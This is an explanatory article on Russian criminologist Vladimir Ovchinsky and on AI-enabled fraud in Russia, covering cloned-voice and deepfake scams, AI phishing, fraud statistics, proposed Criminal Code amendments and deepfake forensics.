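# Vladimir Ovchinsky on deepfakes, AI-enabled fraud and new forms of cybercrime

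## Ovchinsky's career and his writing on technology and crime

Vladimir Semyonovich Ovchinsky, born in Moscow in 1955, is a Russian criminologist, police major general and doctor of law. He headed Russia's Interpol bureau in the late 1990s, has advised the chairman of the Constitutional Court and the interior minister, and writes a blog column on security and world politics. He is also credited with two books on crime in the digital age. No statements by him on particular AI-enabled crimes, such as fraud with faked video or cloned voices, have been found, though he may have made some. His career and recent journalism are easier to establish, and both affect how far to trust him on the subject.

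### The terms

A deepfake is audio, video or an image made or altered with AI so that a real person seems to say or do something they did not. One type is the face swap, which puts a false face over a person's original picture. Researchers at СПб ФИЦ РАН (2025), a St Petersburg centre of the Russian Academy of Sciences, built a prototype program to detect face swaps and so help protect video calls, which fraudsters use heavily.

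Voice cloning uses AI to produce new speech in a particular person's voice from recordings of it. Danil Filippov is deputy head of the investigation department at Russia's Interior Ministry, which runs the police. In June 2026 he told a legal forum in St Petersburg that fraudsters' most dangerous tool is a deepfake that talks to people in the voice of a relative or acquaintance, according to Российская газета's *В МВД назвали самую опасную технологию мошенников* (2026). Звезда's report of the same speech, *В МВД назвали самую опасную технологию мошенников* (2026), includes the ministry's term "deepfake avatar", which means a generated face and voice that can hold a live conversation. Neither Filippov's views nor the ministry's term should be attributed to Ovchinsky.

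Phishing means sending messages that appear to come from a trusted sender to obtain passwords, codes, data or money. It is a form of social engineering, the wider practice of deceiving or pressuring a person into giving up money or access instead of breaking into a system. A phone call in a cloned voice is also social engineering. Russian officials use the term "remote fraud" when the fraudster works by phone or internet and never meets the victim.

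### Police, Interpol and the Constitutional Court

Ovchinsky, a professor's son, graduated with honours from the Interior Ministry's academy in Omsk in 1976. He spent the next ten years in the Moscow region police, then moved to the ministry's All-Russian Research Institute, where he worked until 1992. He was assistant to the minister from 1995 to 1997.

From 1997 to 1999 he headed the Russian bureau of Interpol. Each member country has a national bureau through which its police exchange requests and information with police abroad. The Soviet Union had joined Interpol only in September 1990, and a presidential decree gave the Russian bureau its legal framework in July 1996. The bureau is part of the Interior Ministry and handles only ordinary crime.

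Of his posts, this one is the most relevant to AI-enabled fraud, because the caller, the victim and the account that receives the money may all be in different countries. He would have learned how slow or awkward it can be to get evidence across a border, but not much about generative AI, which arrived some two decades after he left.

He then spent two years as a journalist at the newspaper *Moskovskiye Novosti* and a year as vice-president of SUAL, an aluminium company. From 2004 to 2011 he advised the chairman of the Constitutional Court, which decides whether Russian laws comply with the constitution. He has also advised the Collective Security Treaty Organization, a military alliance of Russia and several other former Soviet states.

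The *Eurasian Law Journal* introduced him in an interview as adviser to the interior minister, but the years he held the post remain unconfirmed. The dates matter because as a serving adviser he would have had a direct route to the minister for his proposals, whereas after retirement he would have been a general commenting from outside. Even proposals he made while in the post would be his own opinion and not ministry policy.

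### Two very different clubs

Ovchinsky belongs to the Council for Foreign and Defence Policy, a Moscow non-governmental body founded in 1992 that brings together politicians, former officials, scholars, business people and journalists. The council is close to the foreign policy establishment. He is also a member of the Izborsky Club, which the nationalist writer Alexander Prokhanov and his allies founded in 2012. The club is openly ideological, and its members want a strong Russian state and reject Western liberalism. Prokhanov also founded *Zavtra*, the newspaper that carries Ovchinsky's blog.

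His membership gives some indication of who reads him, though it does not show that he shares every position of either body. Readers of *Zavtra* already expect to hear about threats from the West, and a warning about technology there has a political context that it would lack in a police bulletin.

### How he came to technology

It is only partly clear how Ovchinsky moved from police work to AI. He has called himself a student of Pobisk Kuznetsov, a Soviet scientist who worked on computerised management systems, so his interest in computing may well predate his interest in AI. However, this connection is weak evidence and has nothing to do with crime.

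His press comments of 2011 and 2012 were about conventional policing. Особая буква's *Владимир Овчинский*, his author profile on the opinion site Osobaya Bukva, describes him as a criminologist and vice-president of the Union of Criminalists and Criminologists. The latest items there concern the siege in which the Toulouse gunman Mohammed Merah died, a proposal to lower the age of criminal responsibility to 12, and a rise in attacks on police officers. Others deal with official claims of success against militants in the North Caucasus and an Interior Ministry forecast of worsening crime. None of the items is about AI. Most are comments on the day's news, and editors presumably chose the topics, so the list is weak evidence of what interested him at the time.

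An account of Ovchinsky's thinking on AI should start with his books. The two most relevant are *Искусственный интеллект. Большие данные. Преступность* ("Artificial Intelligence. Big Data. Crime") and *Криминология цифрового мира* ("Criminology of the Digital World"). They probably date from about 2016 to 2019, when he is thought to have written several books with Elena Larina, but their dates, exact authorship and arguments are unconfirmed. The titles alone are not enough to tell whether he foresaw the use of cloned voices in phone fraud, adopted someone else's forecast, or had something quite different in mind. Any claim in a book he wrote with Larina should be attributed to both of them.

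### Whose words are in the column?

Ovchinsky's public record includes short comments in other people's news stories, interviews, joint work (including a foreword to a criminology textbook with K. K. Goryainov) and signed articles. The signed articles seem to be the best guide to his views because nobody else has edited his words into a story, but they need to be read with care, as his *Zavtra* blog shows.

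In *Спецслужбы США после 11 сентября* (2026) ("US Intelligence Services after 11 September"), which he posted on 14 September, Ovchinsky retells an article that the American site Nextgov/FCW had published three days earlier. In it, former US intelligence officials describe a country that is better at stopping terrorist plots but faces escalating technological threats. This assessment comes from the American article, though readers could mistake it for Ovchinsky's own. He follows his source so closely that he keeps the detail that Rick Ledgett, a former deputy director of the US National Security Agency, made one of his remarks in an email to Nextgov/FCW.

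He had worked the same way ten days before. In *О новой книге Фрэнсиса Фукуямы* (2026) ("On Francis Fukuyama's New Book"), he retold Jonathan Freedland's *Guardian* interview with the American political scientist two days after it was published.

Ovchinsky names the outlet and date near the top of both pieces, so readers can check the source. The columns are useful to Russians who do not follow the English-language press, but they also make it easy to credit him with other people's findings. If one of them gave a figure for losses to deepfake fraud, that figure would be only as reliable as the foreign report it came from. His own contribution is his choice of material and any comment he adds. Two columns from one month are not enough to show that he always works this way, and his books may be more original.

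Ovchinsky's own views are clearer in *25 лет трагедии 11 сентября* (2026) ("25 Years since the Tragedy of 11 September"), from the same month, and they are less reassuring. Before he turns to the American commemorations, he complains that nobody will discuss the "main secret" of the attacks, which is whether religious terrorists under Bin Laden carried them out or whether they were an "internal conspiracy" in the United States. Al-Qaeda planned and carried out the attacks, and the evidence for this is overwhelming. The lapse is hard to excuse in a former head of an Interpol bureau, who is well placed to know how investigators establish responsibility for a crime. It is a good reason not to take his unsourced assertions on trust, about AI or anything else, though readers can still check a figure he passes on from a named report against the original.

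## Deepfakes, cloned voices, automated phishing and organised crime

Ovchinsky has written books about AI and crime, but his specific views on cloned-voice calls, AI-written phishing and criminal groups' AI tools are unconfirmed, so it would be unfair to judge his forecasts. Police, banks and international bodies discussed all three extensively in 2025 and 2026. Readers can compare any claim he makes in *Zavtra* or his books with their evidence, though some of that evidence is weaker than the headlines suggest.

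### Calls from a familiar voice or face

In *When Your Clone Calls* (2026), Šlerka recounts a call that Sharon Brightwell, an American, answered in July 2025. Her phone showed the call as coming from her daughter, and the stammering voice sounded like her daughter's. Only the voice needed AI, since fraudsters were faking caller numbers long before they could clone voices.

Frauds like this usually follow the same stages. The fraudster picks a victim, finds out whom the victim trusts, often from social media or leaked databases, and gets a recording of that person. The fraudster then calls the victim, describes an emergency that leaves no time to check, and asks for money or a code. The money passes through the accounts of intermediaries, whom Russians call "drops", before a bank can freeze it. A caller imitating a boss relies on obedience more than fear, but the stages are much the same.

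AI helps fraudsters most by making victims think they recognise the caller. Without AI, a fraudster had to pose as a stranger with authority, such as a police officer or bank employee, or pass for a relative on a bad line. AI helps much less with moving the stolen money, which still requires accounts and people willing to lend them.

Danil Filippov, the investigator whose June 2026 speech introduced the "deepfake avatar", listed the Interior Ministry's three types of deepfake as the animated photo, the mask and the avatar, according to Вести's *МВД РФ: дипфейк – самая опасная технология, применяемая мошенниками* (2026). An animated photo is a still picture that a neural network sets in motion. The mask appears to be what others call a face swap. The avatar worries Filippov because it works in real time, so it can answer a question that would expose a recorded clip. He said people may carry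 out any instruction if the caller seems to be a boss or relative. "Any" is surely too strong, but he is right that people's usual test of a stranger's story fails when the caller seems to be someone they know.

Recorded fakes still work where nobody expects a conversation. Before Defender of the Fatherland Day in February 2026, fraudsters in Russia used faked video and voice recordings of celebrities and military figures to ask for donations, according to the OECD's *AI-Generated Deepfakes Used in Fraudulent Fundraising Scams in Russia* (2026). AI generated the entry's summary from a news article, so it is better evidence that the scheme existed than of how much money it took. In November the ministry warned of similar fraudsters, who pose online as well-known people and as heads of agencies and organisations, according to Парламентская газета's *МВД: Мошенники выдают себя за известных людей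 через поддельные аккаунты и дипфейки* (2026). Such a fraud may require only a fake account in a manager's name.

In 2025 the Russian company MWS AI showed 1,600 adults ten photographs, four of them generated. More than 60% could not tell the fakes from the real pictures, and 81% accepted one of the fakes as genuine, according to the banking magazine Банковское обозрение in *«Регуляторный топор» против фейков* (2026). The test used still photographs, and people may do better with a voice they have known for years. They may also do worse under the stress of hearing that a daughter is in trouble, which the test did not reproduce.

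### What the Russian figures count

Filippov said that fraudsters had used deepfakes to deceive 4,000 people in the first five months of 2026, or about 26 victims a day. The figure could be too low, because someone fooled by a good clone may never learn that it was fake. It could also be too high, because someone embarrassed at having believed a stranger may prefer to blame AI.

His other figure is an estimate of more than 150,000 online services that can generate deepfakes, which Российская газета attributes to unnamed experts. The figure does not measure crime, and it presumably includes many services that people use for jokes and advertising. There are about 37 such services for every recorded victim, so a shortage of tools probably is not what limits this kind of fraud.

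It is less clear whose losses the 21 billion roubles covers. Вести gives the number of people deceived with deepfakes, then immediately reports that fraudsters stole this sum from victims "in total". If all the money came from those 4,000 people, they lost an average of 5.25 million roubles each. Российская газета, which took its account of the speech from a different news agency, mentions the 4,000 victims but gives no sum.

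A figure from Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, helps to test the possible readings. Its deputy chairman, Stanislav Kuznetsov, said in June 2025 that fraudsters had stolen 295 billion roubles from Russians in 2024, according to PLUSworld's *Fraudsters in Russia make 5-6 million calls on average per day* (2025). At that rate they would steal about 123 billion in five months, roughly six times the 21 billion figure.

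If the 21 billion roubles covers deepfake fraud alone, 4,000 people lost a sixth of what all fraudsters had been taking in a similar period. A few very large losses could raise the average, but that fits poorly with Filippov's remark, in Российская газета's report, that the technique is not yet very widespread. If the sum covers all remote fraud, the ministry's total is only a sixth of what Sberbank's rate implies, so either fraud had collapsed, which nobody claims, or the ministry and Sberbank were counting very different things. The sum seems more likely to cover some category of fraud wider than deepfakes, but the question is open, and the figure is not a reliable measure of losses to deepfakes.

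The Bank of Russia reported a 2.5-fold rise in fraud involving deepfakes over a year, according to PLUSworld's undated *Deepfakes in the criminals' arsenal. How will Russia respond?*. It is unclear whether the rise is in cases, attempts, complaints or money, which could each grow at a different rate. Without a starting number, the increase could be from 40 cases to 100 or from 4,000 to 10,000. Multiplying the ministry's 4,000 by 2.5 would not give a reliable forecast, because the two bodies may define deepfake fraud differently.

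### Phishing that AI writes and sends

A phishing campaign starts with a list of targets and some facts about them. The fraudster writes a message that appears to come from a bank, employer or government office, builds a page to collect whatever the victim types in, and sends the message to as many people as possible. The fraudster then uses the stolen passwords to get into accounts, or sells them.

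AI can reduce the work involved in nearly every stage before the theft. Criminals no longer need language, design or programming skills, according to *Cybercrime in the age of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2026) by UNICRI, the United Nations' crime and justice research institute, because chatbots can supply clean text, convincing images and professional-looking web pages. UNICRI adds that AI can tailor each message to its recipient, for instance by referring to the person's online history. Writing such a message used to take a person about an hour, which was worthwhile when the target was a company's finance director but not when it was a pensioner with modest savings. If AI reduces that time to seconds, targeting the pensioner becomes worthwhile too.

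Fraudsters are also changing how they send phishing emails. INTERPOL's *Fighting AI with AI* describes "polymorphic phishing", in which they rapidly resend an email with slight variations until one gets past the filters. This can work because a filter trained to block one version may not recognise the next.

Russian specialists make similar points. Ekaterina Paliy, of the Interior Ministry's Kikot University in Moscow, concludes in *Criminological and criminal-legal aspects of remote fraud involving deepfake technologies* (2025) that accessible AI gives fraudsters much more scope to personalise attacks and automate social engineering. Maxim Buzinov, who heads a research laboratory at Solar, a Russian company that sells cybersecurity protection, told PLUSworld that large language models, the technology behind chatbots, have significantly lowered the "entry barrier" for novice attackers.

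AI probably helps some gangs more than others. It lets a gang abroad write fluent Russian that it could not write before, while a Russian-speaking gang that defrauds Russians mainly gains the ability to send more messages and personalise them. Nobody knows how much AI has added to losses, because a well-written email does not show whether a person or a chatbot wrote it. A forecast that "AI phishing" will grow is therefore almost impossible to test unless the forecaster names something that investigators can count.

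### Criminal groups that buy or build AI tools

Fraudsters could buy or rent tools well before chatbots existed. Банковское обозрение (2026) explains that sellers offer a package for a one-off fee or a share of the takings. The package usually includes phishing kits, databases, ways to create accounts in bulk, help from money mules, training and technical support. Specialists have described "crime as a service" as a lasting trend since about the late 2000s. The magazine also cites a Bank of Russia review that found that attacks with rented ransomware, which locks a victim's data until the victim pays, rose 50% in 2025. This suggests that the rental market is thriving, but it isn't evidence that the attackers used AI.

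Most groups will therefore probably get AI as part of the tools and services they buy. Someone who rents a phishing kit need not know whether a model wrote the text. There is less evidence about groups that use AI to build their own tools. UNICRI reports that over the previous two years AI had let attackers automate the development of malicious software and attack tools, as well as the attacks themselves. A gang would not have to train its own model to do this, which would be expensive, because an existing model might be able to write the program.

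Europol, the European Union's police agency, warned more broadly in its March 2025 threat assessment that organised crime groups were increasingly using AI to run scams in several languages, produce realistic impersonations for blackmail and generate child sexual abuse material (Nover, 2025). All of these crimes existed before generative AI. In Russian criminology, some studies deal with AI's potential for preventing crime, but too few examine its influence on crime itself, as Rashitkhanov notes in *Трансформация преступности под влиянием искусственного интеллекта* (2026). Ovchinsky's book on AI and crime is one of the few that do, though what it argues about organised groups is unconfirmed. Europol's examples would fit a claim that AI multiplies familiar crimes, but not a claim that it has created whole new categories of organised crime.

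AI-enhanced fraud is 4.5 times more profitable than traditional methods, according to INTERPOL (2026), which also warns that "agentic AI" systems can plan and carry out complete fraud campaigns on their own. The profit ratio gives criminals an obvious motive to adopt AI, but it doesn't show how many have done so. It may also overstate how much AI helps, since the first groups to adopt it may be the ones that were already best at fraud.

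If autonomous campaigns spread, they would matter more than better fakes because they would remove the need for staff. Industrial-scale fraud still involves call centres. *Scammers paradise* (2026), by the Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime (GI-TOC), drew on fieldwork in Georgia and Armenia in October 2025 to examine how far these centres depend on local conditions. Police can raid a call centre because it has premises and employees, but they would have much less to raid if software did the employees' work.

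### The case for ordinary deception

Sberbank's figures are the best evidence that most fraud still relies on social engineering without deepfakes. Kuznetsov said in PLUSworld's report that fraudsters made 8 to 10 million calls a day in Russia in 2024 and 5 to 6 million in 2025. Calls and victims are different units, and most calls fail, but 26 recorded deepfake victims a day is still a tiny number compared with millions of calls. Kuznetsov said the most common approach in 2025 was a call from someone posing as somebody else, which needs only a script and a confident voice.

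In his figures, calls fell by almost 40% between the two years, taking the midpoint of each range, while the amount stolen rose by 15%, so fraudsters were taking nearly twice as much per call. AI might explain part of this, but so might better stolen data or more patient callers. Kuznetsov himself emphasised more sophisticated schemes and scenarios.

Police figures may understate the deepfake threat, because they lag behind events and victims do not always know what they heard. But hidden cases would have to outnumber recorded ones many times over for deepfakes to account for most remote fraud, and Filippov, who has every reason to stress the danger, does not claim that they do. The ministry's advice hardly depends on how common deepfakes are. In July its press centre told people to hang up and call back themselves, according to Вести's *МВД: мошенники активно используют нейросеть для создания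 дипфейков* (2026). This works as well against a human impostor as against a cloned voice, since the person who calls back does not have to spot the fake.

### Forecasts that can be tested

The forecasts available to judge come from officials and academics. Filippov made two in the same speech. The first was that fraudsters will use clones of people's relatives everywhere if the technology develops. This forecast is conditional and has no date, so it can never be shown wrong. The second was that the spread of deepfakes could multiply the number of crimes, as RT reported in *В МВД назвали дипфейки самой опасной технологией мошенников* (2026). "Could" weakens this forecast too, but it can at least be checked. If the ministry counts victims the same way next year, a total below 8,000 for January to May 2027 would mean that the number had not even doubled.

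It is too early to call that forecast right. The ministry was still warning about faked voices and video in mid-November, according to RT's *В МВД рассказали, что мошенники используют ИИ для подделки голоса и видео* (2026), but repeated warnings don't show how often fraudsters use them. Press reports can also blur forecast and fact. In July, Вести ran a headline saying fraudsters were "actively using" neural networks to make deepfakes, but opened the article by saying they would use real-time fakes in the future.

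Klimova, an academic, makes the boldest claim, writing in *Основные положения частной криминалистической методики расследования преступлений, совершенных с использованием технологии дипфейк* (2025), an article on how to investigate crimes committed with deepfakes, that these crimes show "exponential growth". Exponential growth means that a number multiplies by about the same factor in each period, so establishing it takes several years of comparable figures. The Bank of Russia's 2.5-fold rise covers only one period, so it fits a one-off jump from a very low base as well as it fits exponential growth.

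## His recommendations for Russian police and law

No recommendation by Ovchinsky on deepfakes, cloned voices or AI-written phishing is known. Without a dated text, it is unclear whether he wanted longer sentences, more specialist officers or stricter duties for banks, and his views cannot be inferred from other Russians' proposals.

The most promising source is *Кибермафия* ("Cybermafia"), a monograph that Norma published in 2022. Ovchinsky, a former head of an Interpol bureau, may be one of its authors, but this is unconfirmed. According to the publisher's description, it uses UN, Interpol and Europol material to examine organised cybercrime and how states cooperate against it. Any recommendations in it probably predate ChatGPT, which was released at the end of November 2022.

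Russia's own measures are easier to establish. If a measure matches his advice, that alone would not show that he caused it, because police officers in most countries ask for longer sentences and specialist units.

### The fraud law and the proposed amendments

Article 159 of the Criminal Code defines fraud as taking someone's property, or acquiring a right to it, by deception or abuse of trust. This already covers a call in which someone uses a cloned voice to pose as the victim's daughter, because the caller deceives the victim whether a neural network or a human mimic produces the voice. The basic offence has long carried up to two years in prison, rising to ten for an organised group or a sum above one million roubles.

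The 2026 proposals are therefore mostly about punishment. Fraud had become a political issue in Russia by January, as Kolomychenko (2026) argued in *Russia's Cyberfraud Epidemic Is Now a Political Issue*. Elections to the State Duma, the lower house of parliament, were due in September, so deputies had good reason to look tough on fraud that summer.

In July Российская газета reported that the Duma had received a bill to make deepfakes an aggravating circumstance, meaning a fact about a crime that calls for a heavier punishment under the law. The bill covers video and audio recordings, images and "other audiovisual materials" made with AI that imitate words or actions a person never said or did, or that show a person whose identity is generated. In *Заслуженный юрист РФ счёл «оправданным» квалифицировать использование ИИ как отягчающее обстоятельство* (2026), by the radio station Говорит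 Москва, the retired federal judge Sergei Pashin said he thought the idea justified. He explained that it requires an act of parliament because the criminal code's list of aggravating circumstances is exhaustive, so judges cannot add to it.

The wording does not cover a phishing email written by a chatbot, since plain text is neither a recording nor an image. It also might not cover a live phone call in a cloned voice, because such a call need not involve any recording and a voice alone is hardly "audiovisual". Filippov, the Interior Ministry investigator, worries most about real-time fakes. Adding a few words about live communication would cover them.

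A broader draft followed within days. The Investigative Committee, a federal agency for serious crimes that is separate from the Interior Ministry, had prepared its own amendments, according to *ИИ станет отягчающим фактором* (2026) by the news site SecurityLab. Вести describes them as tougher liability for crimes that involve information and communication technologies, AI, proxy servers or VPNs, which hide where a user is connecting from. If the draft is that broad, its obvious flaw is that it cannot separate the worse remote frauds from the milder ones, because they all use communication technology, if only a telephone. A gang with a deepfake avatar would be punished no more severely than a gang with a phone and a script.

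Duma deputy Alexander Tolmachev said in *Нейросеть подпишет приговор* (2026), by the news site Life.ru, that the draft would not punish people for using AI as such, but would mean heavier sentences when they used it for crimes such as blackmail and fraud. Звезда reported that Anton Tkachev, first deputy chairman of the Duma's information policy committee, also backed the idea.

On 24 September Sergey Kalinin, a senior official in the Interior Ministry's cybercrime directorate, said the ministry wanted the use of AI to count as an aggravating circumstance in offences such as slander, illegal access to computer data and the creation of malicious software, according to *МВД хочет строже наказывать за преступления с использованием ИИ* (2026) by the news agency Накануне.RU. Fraud is not among the examples, though Kalinin may not have meant them as a complete list.

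A day later Senator Artem Sheikin told Парламентская газета that the law could take account of AI when a criminal deliberately used it to increase the scale of a crime, but that the conditions for this needed exact wording. His test would cover almost the opposite cases to those covered by the July bill. It would apply to a gang that sent a million AI-written emails, but perhaps not to one that used a cloned voice to rob a single pensioner.

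Others want to go further. Ekaterina Torkunova, a law professor at MGIMO, the Foreign Ministry's university, called for a separate offence for crimes committed with AI, according to the legal news agency РАПСИ (*Торкунова предложила ввести отдельный состав за преступления с применением ИИ*, 2026). This would probably create more problems than it solved. A gang that used a chatbot to polish its phishing emails would have committed a different crime from a gang that used a human proofreader, even if their victims had lost the same amount in the same way. Yevgeny Masharov, a member of the consultative Public Chamber, made another proposal in October, but its terms are unconfirmed.

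None of these amendments appears to have become law. Kalinin was still speaking of a proposal in late September, two months after the bill reached the Duma. Alikhadzhieva (2025) analysed an earlier bill, 718538-8, on crimes that use technology to assume another person's identity, in *Перспективы установления уголовной ответственности за совершение преступлений с использованием технологий подмены личности*. The deputies started again in 2026, which suggests that the earlier bill had stalled.

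The Duma moved much faster on a general bill to support AI development. Парламентская газета reports that the Duma's council sent the bill out for comment on 25 June, and that deputies passed it at first reading on 7 July and scheduled the second reading for the next day.

### Would heavier sentences help?

A judge weighs an aggravating circumstance when choosing a sentence within the existing range. The July bill would therefore not change the ten-year maximum for fraud or add a fixed term to anyone's sentence. A "qualifying feature", the term used in the report of Sheikin's remarks, is stronger because lawmakers write it into the article on a particular crime, where it raises the sentencing range.

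The bill's clearest effect would be on defendants who cooperate. Under the code, someone who confesses, helps investigators or compensates the victim normally faces no more than two-thirds of the maximum sentence, or six years and eight months if the maximum is ten years. But this limit applies only where there are no aggravating circumstances. Under the bill, a gang member who had used a cloned voice would lose it, and so have less reason to tell police who ran the call centre. That information may be more useful to investigators than a longer sentence.

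Deterrence is a weaker argument for the bill than its supporters suppose. Criminologists have generally found that the likelihood of being caught deters people more than the length of the sentence, and a caller abroad has little reason to fear a Russian court. Russian police can most easily reach couriers and the "drops" who lend their bank accounts, and many of these people never hear the call. A court should not give a courier a longer sentence for a deepfake that the courier knew nothing about, so the amendment would often not affect the people on trial either.

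Andrei Knyazev, a Moscow defence lawyer, made much the same point to Вести. He said the change would "probably" help, but that it would help more if police set up specialist units and recruited young people who understood the technology, since many offenders were abroad. The headline left out "probably" and had him saying that the change would reduce crime. Звезда reported that a member of the Digital Development Ministry's public council opposed heavier penalties outright, preferring action against organised crime and better digital literacy.

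There is still a reasonable case for the amendment. A scammer who clones a daughter's voice exploits her family's trust in her, which a stranger reading from a script cannot do, and a court might fairly treat that as worse than an ordinary lie. This justifies a longer sentence as deserved punishment, whether or not it reduces the number of calls.

Russian police need help from other states to reach the callers. The UN Convention against Cybercrime, which Russia proposed and the General Assembly adopted in December 2024, provides for states to share electronic evidence, but it is unlikely to help with call centres in Ukraine. Russian officials say that many of the centres that target Russians are there, and Ukrainian police will not raid them at Moscow's request during a war. Cooperation is more likely to work with third countries that the money passes through.

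### Stopping the money and watching the calls

Some of Russia's most useful measures have nothing to do with AI. Since July 2024, banks have had to hold a transfer for two days if the receiving account is in the Bank of Russia's database of suspected fraudsters' accounts. A bank that doesn't hold such a transfer must refund the customer. The delay gives a frightened parent time to call the real daughter. But the account of a newly recruited "drop" (money mule) will not be in the database yet. In 2025 Russia also made it a crime to hand over a bank card for such transfers, so people within reach of the police at least risk prosecution.

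Monitoring the calls themselves is far more intrusive. In *Электронное дело на каждого россиянина* (2025), Система, an investigative project of Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty, examined the Digital Development Ministry's specification for a national anti-fraud platform. The platform was to process up to 360 million calls a day and use AI to analyse people's behaviour online, with components at every stage of communication, starting with the phone companies' networks. It would compile files on practically all Russians as well as on fraudsters. The finished system may be more modest, but the specification is the ministry's own procurement document, so it shows what the ministry intended to build. A law signed in April 2025 provided for a state anti-fraud system.

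Such a system would have to be very accurate. About 1.5% of those 360 million calls would be fraudulent, based on Sberbank's figures for 2025. If the software caught 95% of the fraudulent calls and wrongly flagged only 1% of the honest ones, it would raise about 5.2 million correct alarms and 3.5 million false ones a day, so two in five alarms would be false. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.1% of honest calls would reduce that to about one in sixteen. This might be tolerable if an alarm only put a warning on someone's screen, but not if it blocked the call or went into a permanent file.

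Russian police already use AI on a large scale. According to the Blavatnik School of Government at Oxford, Moscow's Safe City project has an interactive map that predicts which districts are more likely to have crime, and facial recognition cameras that cover streets and transport. Such a map may help police decide where to send patrols, but it is little use against a fraudster who could be calling from any city or country. Using data to police remote fraud means collecting call and payment records, which reveal much more about people than a map of burglaries does.

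The danger of misuse is real. In *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights found that Russia had violated the rights of a man whom police tracked down with facial recognition after he staged a peaceful solo protest on the Moscow metro. Supporters of the platform can fairly reply that fraud does enormous harm and that phone companies already hold much of the data. Strict limits on access and independent oversight would partly address the concern about misuse, but the Glukhin case gives little reason to expect Russia to adopt either.

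### Classifying and proving a deepfake

A cloned-voice call is fraud if the victim believes the voice and sends the money, but under 2017 Supreme Court guidance it is theft if the victim reads out a code and the caller uses it to empty the account. Ordinary fraud also does not fit well when a criminal uses a fake face to pass a bank's automated identity check, because the criminal has not deceived a person. An amendment confined to Article 159 would miss many of these cases. This is a good argument for the July bill's use of the general list of aggravating circumstances, which applies across the code.

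Prosecutors would then have to prove that AI made the voice and that the defendant knew it. Investigators need a recording for this, because people also mistake human impostors for relatives, and a victim's testimony that the caller sounded like her daughter cannot show that AI was used. Russian law requires phone companies to store calls for up to six months, so a recording of an ordinary call may survive if the victim goes to the police quickly. A call through an encrypted messaging app usually leaves nothing to examine unless the victim recorded it.

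Detection is difficult even with a recording. Detectors learn the traces that known generators leave, and a new generator may leave different ones. Phone networks also compress speech and cut off some frequencies, which can remove details an examiner needs. According to reports in July 2026, the Interior Ministry was testing deepfake detection software, but no published error rates have been found. Without them, it is hard to judge from the tests how the software would perform in a real case.

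A voice-clone detector's usefulness depends largely on where the police use it. Scanning the whole phone network for cloned voices would create a worse false-alarm problem than scanning for fraud in general, because cloned-voice calls are a small fraction of all fraudulent calls. A detector that wrongly flagged one call in a thousand would produce 360,000 false alarms on a day when the platform was working at full capacity. In a laboratory, an examiner has one suspicious recording, genuine samples of the daughter's voice and time to try several methods, so a fallible detector can still be useful as one piece of evidence among several.

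Deepfakes also make genuine recordings easier to dispute. A defendant can now claim that a recording is fake, and the court must take the claim seriously without letting such claims discredit every recording. In *Технология «дипфейк»*, Stepanov and Basangov (2026), of a legal research institute attached to the Russian government, discuss the effect on standards of proof. Volgin (2026), in *Криминалистические аспекты распознания дипфейков*, treats recognising deepfakes as a separate forensic problem. Courts may struggle to give such disputes the time they need. The Blavatnik School of Government links the spread of AI in Russian justice partly to a shortage of judges and prosecutors, and notes that AI has helped draft decisions in some cases.

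The best proof will often come from outside the recording. A seized laptop may hold the cloning software, the sample of the daughter's voice and the finished file, while payment records may show who subscribed to the service. This evidence remains useful when a better generator appears, and it can link the fake to a particular person, which no detector can do. But police have to find the laptop, and if the caller is abroad they will need another country's help.
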